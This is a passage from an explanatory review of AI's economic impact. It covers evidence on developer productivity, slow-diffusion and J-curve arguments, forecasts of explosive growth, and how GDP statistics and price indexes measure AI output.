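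METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Tasks had become difficult to time too, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

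### A company that tried to double its output

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover all the work that developers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured progress in merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a developer submits for review and the company then adds to its software. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

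The company roughly reached its goal, but only in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and then kept rising with experience. To separate AI from other causes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. With their strictest controls, AI use explains an increase of about 50 percent, so other things may have contributed to the doubling. Longer working time accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The additional pull requests were larger than before, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting the same work into more requests.

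An increase of 50 percent is far above most earlier estimates, but conditions at this company were unusually good. It paid for AI tools without limits on use, and He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gain was concentrated in newer projects and barely present in old code, and many large firms have a lot of old code.

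A pull request is also not a sale, so twice as many of them need not raise the company's value added.

### Where the saved time goes

Some of the time saved goes into checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human reviewers did, and the human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to reverse or repair changes more often than before, so quality does not seem to have suffered yet. But reviewers also learn how the software works by reading its code, and if they stopped reading it, a count of pull requests would not show the loss of that knowledge.

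Checking takes time in other occupations too. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. Of the new tasks chatbots had created, 35 percent involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26 percent involved fitting the tools into existing work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, a tenth reported new work because of them, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

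In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas lists code reviews, meetings and coordination with colleagues as steps that faster coding doesn't shorten. Suppose a new feature takes ten days, three of them spent writing code. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes eight and a half days, or 15 percent less. Even if writing the code took no time, the feature would still take seven days.

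In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

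| Measure | Output with AI, relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step from writing code to releasing a finished version. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still do, such as review. The estimate for the whole economy depends heavily on which measure is used. If 2.8 times as many commits meant 2.8 times as much useful software from the same staff, each unit would take 64 percent less labour. Software developers earn 2.3 percent of wages, so Hulten's formula would then give a gain of about 0.9 percent of GDP. Measured by releases, the labour saving is 23 percent and the gain is about 0.3 percent. The second figure is probably more accurate because customers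 use releases, not commits, although a release can contain more than it used to.

A release adds little to the economy if nobody wants it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and only slightly in others, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of them. A growing share of apps find almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them; the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains could be.

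Workers seem to take very little of the saved time as leisure. In the Danish survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks and about 30 percent spent more time on the same task, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or time off. Moving to other tasks should raise output if those tasks are worth doing. Yet Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings.

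Humlum and Vestergaard also checked whether chatbots had changed pay or working hours. They linked the survey to official records and compared users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. Two years after the launch, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and employed about as many people as other workplaces did.

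This is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet changed the Danish labour market much, but weaker evidence about output. Employers could have kept the gains as profit or passed them to customers through lower prices, and the researchers' data on company finances end in 2022. The pay records end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

### The list of tasks keeps changing

The main objection to these small forecasts is that they treat the set of tasks AI can do as fixed, or nearly so. Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from ratings made when language models could do much less, and his savings figure comes from early chatbots. Models now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A tool that cuts 20 hours of work to two saves 90 percent of the time, compared with his 27 percent, although few tasks may allow such a large saving.

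The savings have already grown in the one field where researchers have measured several generations of tools in the same way. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 percent, while all three generations together raised them by 30 percent. An economist who still used the first number in Hulten's formula would now underestimate the effect by a factor of about two and a half.

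Larger inputs can produce a much larger estimate. The MIT Stone Center also lists three scenarios from a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues. In the most extreme one, AI affects half of all tasks, people use it in 60 percent of the cases where it applies, and it more than doubles productivity in each. TFP is then 13.4 percent higher after six years, a gain of 2.1 percentage points a year. In the modest scenario the gain is 0.12 points a year, close to Acemoglu's figure.

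However, better models don't automatically produce larger savings. He and colleagues looked for an extra gain after each of three major model releases in 2025 and 2026 and found no clear one. They could not see which model each developer was using, so they could have missed a real effect. But the developers' gains grew with experience using the tools, and the growing load on reviewers would limit the gains from a better model too.

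Hulten's formula allows for steady progress if the savings keep growing. With labour at 60 percent of costs, AI would have to save a further 1.7 percent of all labour costs each year, through new tasks or better tools, to add one percentage point to annual growth. That is nearly three times the email saving.

Even then, the calculation counts only savings on work that people already do. Arnon says his projection leaves out new products, new kinds of work, changes in quality and any effect of AI on innovation. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate could be a lower bound because it leaves out the effect on innovation. If AI helps people find new ideas, it could raise the growth rate permanently, and the cost share of today's research would be a poor guide to the size of that increase.

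## The view that large gains will arrive slowly and stay bounded

Small savings today could still be followed by large ones. American factories had electric motors for about thirty years before their productivity rose sharply, and computers took even longer to show up in the productivity figures. Many economists expect AI to follow a similar course. They think AI's share of GDP is small because firms have only begun to work out how to use it. On this view, the eventual gain could be very large, but it would take decades to arrive, and growth would stay in single digits.

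In the comparison, AI counts as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions.

### Electricity and computers

Factories began to switch from steam to electricity in the 1890s. Rinehart (2024) writes in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* that electricity overtook steam around 1920 and that the transition ended in the 1940s, about 50 years after it began. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. Manufacturing productivity accelerated only in the 1920s, when it grew about 5 percent a year.

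In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. As Baily and colleagues explain, electric motors wasted less energy than belts and let firms organise production more flexibly. An owner who replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the belts gained little. Larger gains required a motor for each machine, a new layout and often a new building, and few owners would scrap a working factory to get them.

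Other technologies spread at very different speeds. According to Rinehart, farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another 20 years to become common in the Corn Belt. Automatic machines took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle economists now call the Solow paradox. In *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese essay on AI and growth, 梁 (2026) dates computers' first visible contribution to the mid-1990s. 梁 sees a similar puzzle in China today, where growth was 5.2 percent in 2023 and 5.0 percent in both 2024 and 2025 despite rapid progress in AI.

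US labour productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year from the mid-1970s to 1995 and about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then fell back to about 1.5 percent. Those nine fast years left output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Computers therefore brought a large gain, but mostly by raising the level of productivity rather than its long-run growth rate.

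Electricity and computers have not changed the long-run growth trend much, though they may have kept growth from falling. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, notes that US GDP per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones, a Stanford economist who joined Anthropic on leave in June 2026, thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly every task that holds output back. But he expects this to take decades, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title.

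A delay doesn't prove that a gain is coming. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) imagines an economist in the late 1960s predicting that growth would double because more people were going to university, calculation was getting much cheaper and engineers were already using computers to design better computers. Instead, US growth slumped after 1970.

### The productivity J-curve

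To use a new technology, a firm often needs things it can't simply buy, such as trained staff and new procedures. Developing them takes up time that employees could otherwise spend on work for customers. National accounts count software and research as investment but treat most training and reorganisation as running costs. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms prepare and rises once the preparations increase output. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues named this pattern the productivity J-curve. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* also attributes the early drop to learning, since the skills to use a general-purpose technology spread later than the technology.

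The translation agency's staff work 20,000 hours a year and add $45 of value per hour. Suppose they spend a tenth of one year learning to use AI and rebuilding the agency's procedures, so they translate 10 percent less that year. From the next year on, they add $50 per hour.

| | Measured value added per hour | Counting the preparation as investment |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| Year of preparation | $40.50 | $45.00 |
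| Afterwards | $50.00 | $50.00 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent in the year of preparation, although the agency has put $90,000 worth of work into something useful. Afterwards, measured growth in total factor productivity is too high, because part of the gain is a return on an asset that statisticians never counted.

For a whole country, the error in measured growth depends on how quickly this uncounted investment rises. If it went from zero to 1 percent of GDP over four years, measured growth would be about a quarter of a percentage point too low each year. If it then stayed at 1 percent, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. The J-curve could therefore hide a modest gain from AI, but could hide a very large one only if firms were rapidly increasing their spending on preparation.

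*Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) models an economy in which firms must make such investments before they can benefit from a new technology. Measured TFP first falls and then rises, while inflation goes up at once because firms spend more before they can produce more. Higher interest rates do little to slow adoption in the model. Bank data fit this result. Since early 2023, lending commitments for investment have grown about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for the same banks' other borrowers, even though loan rates for the firms in those industries rose 0.4 percentage points more.

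Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan consider the US economy consistent with the early part of a J-curve, because AI investment has surged while TFP growth has stayed near its historical average. But the figures would look the same if AI had no effect on productivity. There is also no clear dip in recent TFP growth for a J-curve to explain.

Data on individual firms provide better evidence. Kristina McElheran and colleagues, whom Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan cite, studied American manufacturers that adopted AI for industrial uses. Productivity fell at first, especially at older firms, but early adopters grew faster in later years. The data end in 2021, however, before language models came into wide use.

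Firms may also be using AI in ways that never lead to the second half of the curve. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects no break in the productivity data until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it. Wolfers (2026), writing in late November in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, was still waiting for a productivity boom.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

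How long a gain lasts depends on what kind of invention AI is. Baily and colleagues compare three possibilities.

The light bulb, like AI that only speeds up email, adds to productivity growth until every workplace has it.

The dynamo, a machine that turns mechanical energy into electricity, is an example of a general-purpose technology. It led to new products, processes and factory layouts, each of which gave productivity a one-time boost, as the light bulb did. Suppose each of these inventions raises productivity by 2 percent over ten years, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. If a new one arrives every two years, five are spreading at any time, and together they add one percentage point to annual growth. This boost to growth lasts as long as the inventions keep coming, then fades within ten years if they stop.

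The microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues call inventions like this "inventions in the method of invention" and expect them to raise growth for longer because they lower the cost of every later discovery.

One forecast in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) combines a temporary and a lasting effect on growth. It assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that they account for 60 percent of the economy, which raises output by 18 percent over ten years. It also assumes that faster innovation raises annual growth by one percentage point. That adds only about 10 percent to output after ten years and takes about 17 years to overtake the 18 percent gain, so it would be hard to tell from early data which effect will matter more.

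Baily and colleagues see signs that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a research tool, like the microscope. A newer article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), points to a steady series of related inventions, from chat interfaces to agents, and to rapid improvement in the underlying technology. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, while a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of computing power fell by a factor of almost 60. Better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

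They have become a little more cautious about the conclusion. In 2025 they wrote of "substantial evidence" that generative AI belongs in both categories, and in 2026 of "suggestive evidence". Some of the case studies behind the newer article found that attempts to use AI had so far been disappointing. Past growth also includes the effects of earlier information technology, which are fading, and AI has to replace those effects before it can raise growth.

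Even AI that speeds up research need not produce explosive growth. If AI made research permanently twice as productive, growth might be faster for a long time without continuing to accelerate. Continued acceleration would require AI to keep improving research tools, including AI itself, fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of making new discoveries.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

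*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but remained tools under human control. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages through which AI changes the economy. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as a program that drafts a doctor's notes. Adoption is a hospital's decision to use the program, and diffusion is its spread through medicine. Rapid invention doesn't remove the delays at the other stages. A hospital still has to test the program, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor treat highly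 consequential tasks separately because these delays tend to be longest where errors do the most harm.

Better models are therefore not evidence against their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who came round to their view after being disappointed by GPT-5, an OpenAI model released that year, may have misunderstood the view. A model can prove a theorem without changing how a hospital or a building site works. Their view would be hard to defend if major new capabilities regularly spread through such workplaces within two or three years of appearing.

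They describe slow change as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. In July, Narayanan (2026) added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes this possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

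Some people who work on AI also expect a slow transition. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI a "rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the full change could take a century. One reason he gives is that AI, unlike earlier industrial revolutions, has brought most people few tangible new goods.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Surveys of AI adoption give very different figures. The Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of US firms used AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the samples. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, only a handful of which are large corporations, while large corporations make up much of McKinsey's sample.

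Newer figures show more use. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of businesses use AI, and that more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) has the latest figures for workers.

| | Earlier survey | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 17%, March 2026 | 25%, reported December 2026 |
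| US employees using AI at work at all (Gallup) | 50%, late 2025 | 53%, third quarter of 2026 |
| US employees using it daily (Gallup) | 13%, late 2025 | 16%, third quarter of 2026 |

The share of employees who use AI every day rose by three percentage points in three quarters. At that pace, it would not reach half until about 2035, though adoption often speeds up in its middle stages.

Adoption by firms is also a weak measure of results, because a company counts as a user whether it has reorganised its main business around AI or has a few employees who draft letters with it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (August 2026) found that only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

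However, people have taken up AI quickly compared with earlier technologies. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that nearly 40 percent of Americans of working age were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. It spread faster than personal computers or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. At work, it spread about as fast as personal computers. One reason is that most people already had the computer or phone they needed. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, nonetheless sees the way people are fitting it into their lives as entirely ordinary.

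Counting users also leaves out how much each person uses AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, far faster than the number of people who use AI at work. Part of that growth came from customers switching between suppliers, but much of it must have come from heavier use. Agents that work for hours without supervision would add to revenue but barely change Gallup's figures.

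### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and they suggest 4–5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think a capabilities explosion is already happening. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Moll has also bet money on a related claim, under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

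Baseline growth of 4–5 percent a year is optimistic by most standards. Even Aghion and Bunel's estimate would raise growth from 2 percent to less than 3. Growth of 4–5 percent would roughly double output in 15 years, but growth would probably rise gradually. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling output within 15 would require about 6.1 percent a year for the other ten. Moll and Imas stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. They note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

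People who hold this view accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, this limit disappears. Suppose each dollar of capital then produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of all capital wears out each year. If people invest a fifth of output, the economy grows by 0.2 × 40 − 5, or 3 percent a year. If they invest two fifths, it grows by 11 percent. Moll and Imas get a short-term growth explosion from a textbook model based on the same logic. But they argue that five assumptions must all hold for it to happen in reality.

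Explosive growth would require automation that is fast and reaches the whole economy, and the survey figures above show how far away that is. Rinehart argues that it would require adoption without any friction, with data centres that need no time for permits and businesses that switch to new methods immediately. That is too strict, since growth could be very fast despite some delays, but the delays would have to be much shorter than in the past.

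Explosive growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. If automated goods become very cheap, people may spend more of their income on things AI can't supply, such as scarce physical inputs, messy jobs or services they want from a person. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls these services the relational sector and expects it to gain workers much as factories and offices once did from farms. As spending shifts away from the automated sectors, further progress in them adds less to GDP growth.

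Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which automation produces either growth rate, depending on how saving responds. This fits the calculation above, where growth depended on the share of output invested. In the model, households that spend everything they earn suffer large losses.

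Rapid growth also requires that AI-driven cyberattacks not destroy much of what the economy produces. This assumption differs from the others because a single attack, however costly, would lower the level of output once. To keep growth low for years, attacks would have to continue or make firms reluctant to connect AI to important systems.

Finally, AI has to automate research and development so thoroughly that technology advances explosively. This would be an extreme case of what Baily and colleagues describe when they compare AI to the microscope.

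Double-digit growth looks unlikely if it requires all five assumptions. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 17 percent. But they aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. All five may not be necessary either. In the example above, investment alone raised growth to 11 percent without any new technology. And if several assumptions held only in part, growth could end up above the baseline, between 5 and 10 percent.

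Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed a great deal. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. The high forecasts could still be right, and programmers may be seeing early what will later happen elsewhere.

Nobody who predicts double-digit growth seems to have published a point-by-point answer to the essay. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), published a few weeks before it, suggests that different beliefs about how the world changes keep the two sides far apart, even when they have an incentive to agree.

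### Agents that install themselves

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps of work on its own) can do some of the work needed to adopt it. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, move old data into new formats and help to train the staff. If much of the delay in adopting past technologies came from a shortage of people who could do this kind of work, those technologies may be a poor guide to AI.

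Shorter preparation would also make the J-curve shallower. If agents cut the translation agency's preparation from 2,000 hours to 200, measured productivity would fall by 1 percent that year instead of 10. New firms could avoid most of the problem by organising around AI from the start, and then take customers from older competitors.

Software development offers some support for this idea. The company that He and colleagues studied roughly doubled its output of code changes in ten months, very fast compared with the electrification of factories, though old code barely benefited. Elsewhere, people still need to adapt. The Danish workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey had to fit chatbots into their existing work.

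Much of the remaining delay comes from waiting for people to approve changes rather than from technical work. An agent can prepare a building permit application, but the planning office still decides when to approve it. If an agent redesigns a hospital's procedures, managers, doctors and insurers still have to agree to them.

EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports a related argument by Imas and several co-authors. They suggest that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can handle coordination within firms. AI could pass the first threshold and still leave managers to do most of the reorganising. If it could also coordinate the work, adoption could be much faster, at least in firms that deal mainly with information.

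Office and software work will therefore probably adapt faster than past delays suggest. Those delays remain a better guide to construction, medicine and other fields where physical work, regulation or liability limits how quickly work can change.

A shorter delay would change growth a great deal even if the eventual gain stayed the same. The table assumes that AI makes the economy 50 percent larger than it would be with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

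| Time for the full gain to arrive | Annual growth during that time |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 3.4% |
| 15 years | 4.8% |
| 5 years | 10.6% |

If the gain takes 15 years to arrive, growth is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, but if agents shorten this to five years, growth reaches double digits. In either case, growth then returns to 2 percent unless AI keeps producing new gains.

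## The view that GDP statistics miss much of what AI produces

Some economists think AI's share of GDP looks small partly because the official figures leave out much of what AI produces or misjudge how quickly it is getting cheaper. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak write in *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP* that the national accounts have no separate line for AI and that government agencies don't yet collect prices specifically for AI products.

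In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate AI output from the computing used to produce it instead of from company sales, so their figures include chatbots that people use for free. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

### From electricity to AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey estimate US spending on AI computing from electricity use, because a given set of chips does more computing when it uses more power. They take projections of data centres' electricity use, work out how many hours each type of chip must have run, and multiply those hours by the chip's hourly rental price. This gives $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. An alternative worldwide estimate from chip sales agrees reasonably well once they allow for its wider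 coverage.

They then divide the computing equally between research and training, which produce new models, and inference, which runs finished models to answer requests. Data on the real split are very scarce, so they rely on anecdotal evidence.

Korinek and McKelvey convert AI spending into a counterpart of GDP by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour and sells AI services to everyone else. Its GDP is what it produces minus those imports. They count training as investment and assume that the price of AI services is 1.5 times the cost of the computing used.

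| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity and labour | 4.2 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

US GDP was roughly $31 trillion in 2025, so AI GDP was about 0.8 percent of it.

That share probably overstates what AI companies sold. Korinek and McKelvey calculate the $164 billion for AI services from computing costs, and actual sales appear to have been much lower. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), puts worldwide revenue from AI applications, models, tools and cloud services at about $72 billion in 2025. Part of the difference is probably computing that companies gave away or used themselves.

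### How falling prices hide rising quantities

Korinek and McKelvey's most striking result comes from adjusting for quality. They use price data from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They track the price of the cheapest model that reaches each level of performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the price per token fell about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But models' answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell 16-fold (35 divided by 2.2), or about 94 percent a year.

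Suppose a company sells one million answers at $1 each. A year later, it sells 39 million answers of the same quality at 6.25 cents each.

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an answer | $1.00 | $0.0625 | −94% |
| Answers sold | 1 million | 39 million | 3,800% |
| Revenue | $1.0 million | $2.4 million | 140% |

Someone who looked only at revenue would see a fast-growing company but miss most of the increase in its output. These numbers are close to Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for inference. For training, they assume that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year. Combining training and inference, they estimate that real AI GDP grew about 2,600 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while nominal AI GDP grew about 145 percent a year.

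Semiconductors followed a similar pattern for decades. Each generation of chips was much cheaper for the same performance, so quality-adjusted output rose enormously while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest. Korinek and McKelvey note that official statistics still understated how fast chip prices fell.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) describes the cause, which also affects AI. A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month and averages the changes. This works badly when existing products keep their prices and the improvement comes from new ones. If a company releases a much better model at the price of its old one, the index records no change. BLS uses this method for software in the consumer price index.

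The alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on a product's features and then compares prices for the same features. Official statistics already use hedonic adjustments for some products. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives the example of the US consumer price index for computers, which fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. A computer with the features of a 2005 model would have cost that much less in 2018, but few people still wanted one, so buyers did not spend three quarters less on the computers they bought.

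### What the missing quality could add to growth

AI GDP in 2025 was $31.2 trillion measured in 2023 prices, about as much as the entire US economy produced. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure is a poor measure of AI's importance to the economy.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if the quality improvements had passed fully into final output. They present these figures as upper bounds. A rough calculation for 2024 gives a similar number, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions.

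| Prices used | AI GDP in 2023 | AI GDP in 2024 | Increase as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 prices | $42 billion | $1,132 billion | 3.9% |
| 2024 prices | $4 billion | $102 billion | 0.3% |

The official method takes a geometric average of growth at the old and new prices, which here gives about 2 percent. For most products the two growth figures are nearly the same, but here they differ by a factor of more than ten, so the average depends heavily on exactly how much prices fell.

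The bound also assumes that a 16-fold improvement in AI brings a 16-fold improvement in what people make with it. The translation agency's $50,000 subscription may buy far more capability this year than last, but if the agency produces the same translations, its customers are no better off. A better price index would show higher real output at the AI company and equally higher real inputs at the agency, which would cancel out in GDP. The correction changes GDP only when AI goes to a final use, such as a household subscription. Korinek and McKelvey don't offer the bound as an estimate because, they say, economists don't yet understand well how AI services turn into final goods.

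Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs economists calculated that AI had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion since 2022, with most of the increase missing from official figures. One reason they gave is that a chip counts toward GDP only when someone buys a finished product containing it, such as a laptop. But the laptop's price includes the chip, so this rule mostly affects when the chip's value appears in GDP. Even the full $160 billion would be about half a percent of annual GDP.

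Training is more likely to be missing from GDP, because companies often record it as a running expense. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, training rose by $64 billion in 2025. If official statistics had missed all of that increase, they would have understated GDP growth that year by about 0.2 percentage points. They probably missed less, since they already count research and development as investment.

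Much of this investment also loses its value quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks and falls 96 percent within a year, mainly because rivals release newer models. They estimate that only a seventh to a quarter of investment in model versions adds to the total stock, while the rest replaces value that existing versions have lost. GDP counts all of this investment because it does not subtract depreciation. The expertise that developers carry over to their next models lasts longer.

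### How fast AI prices really fall

Other researchers find smaller price falls than Korinek and McKelvey. Zhang and colleagues build hedonic indexes from the list prices of many models, as does Zhu. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, track the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score. The last column below shows how much AI output would grow if spending rose 142 percent, which is Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for computing spending in 2025.

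| Estimate | What it measures | Price fall per year | Growth in AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Models already on sale | 7% | 160% |
| Zhu, hedonic | All models with capability scores | 40% | 300% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models weighted by use | 71% | 730% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Models with the best value for money | 80–90% | 1,100–2,300% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model at each performance level | 94% | 3,800% |

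AI output grows very quickly on every hedonic estimate, but its effect on GDP would be much smaller if prices fell by Zhu's 40 percent rather than by Korinek and McKelvey's figures. The upper bound on that effect for 2025 would drop from 4 percentage points to less than one.

The estimates cover different periods, which explains some of the gap. Estimates that follow the cheapest model also measure what buyers could save by switching to it at once, but many prefer to buy better models. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell only 17 percent a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the most advanced models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year because they are larger and do more reasoning.

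The fall may also have slowed. The whole decline in Zhu's main index took place in 2025, with none between January and July 2026. Zhu also couldn't establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but that result is weak because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered few of the cheapest models.

### Better scores and trivial uses

All the quality-adjusted estimates rely on benchmarks, which measure economic value only indirectly. A model that scores twice as high on a mathematics test is not necessarily worth twice as much to an insurance office.

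The scores themselves can also be misleading, because a model may have seen the test questions during training. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of the models barely changed. But a price index also depends on how much better one model is than another, and with one standard correction for measurement error, the estimated price fall shrank from 53 to 30 percent a year.

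Conversable Economist objects more broadly that extra speed and power may be very useful up to a point but add little beyond it. A 2,000 percent increase in quality-adjusted AI therefore need not be worth 2,000 percent more to its users. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email may get nothing extra from a model that can also prove theorems. Korinek and McKelvey accept that people often use needlessly powerful models for simple tasks, or use AI where it barely helps.

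Prices are consistent with this objection. In Zhu's data, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest part and 1.9 times as much in the latest. Stronger competition among developers could also have narrowed this gap, so prices alone don't show how much buyers value the extra capability.

### What chatbots are worth to the people who use them

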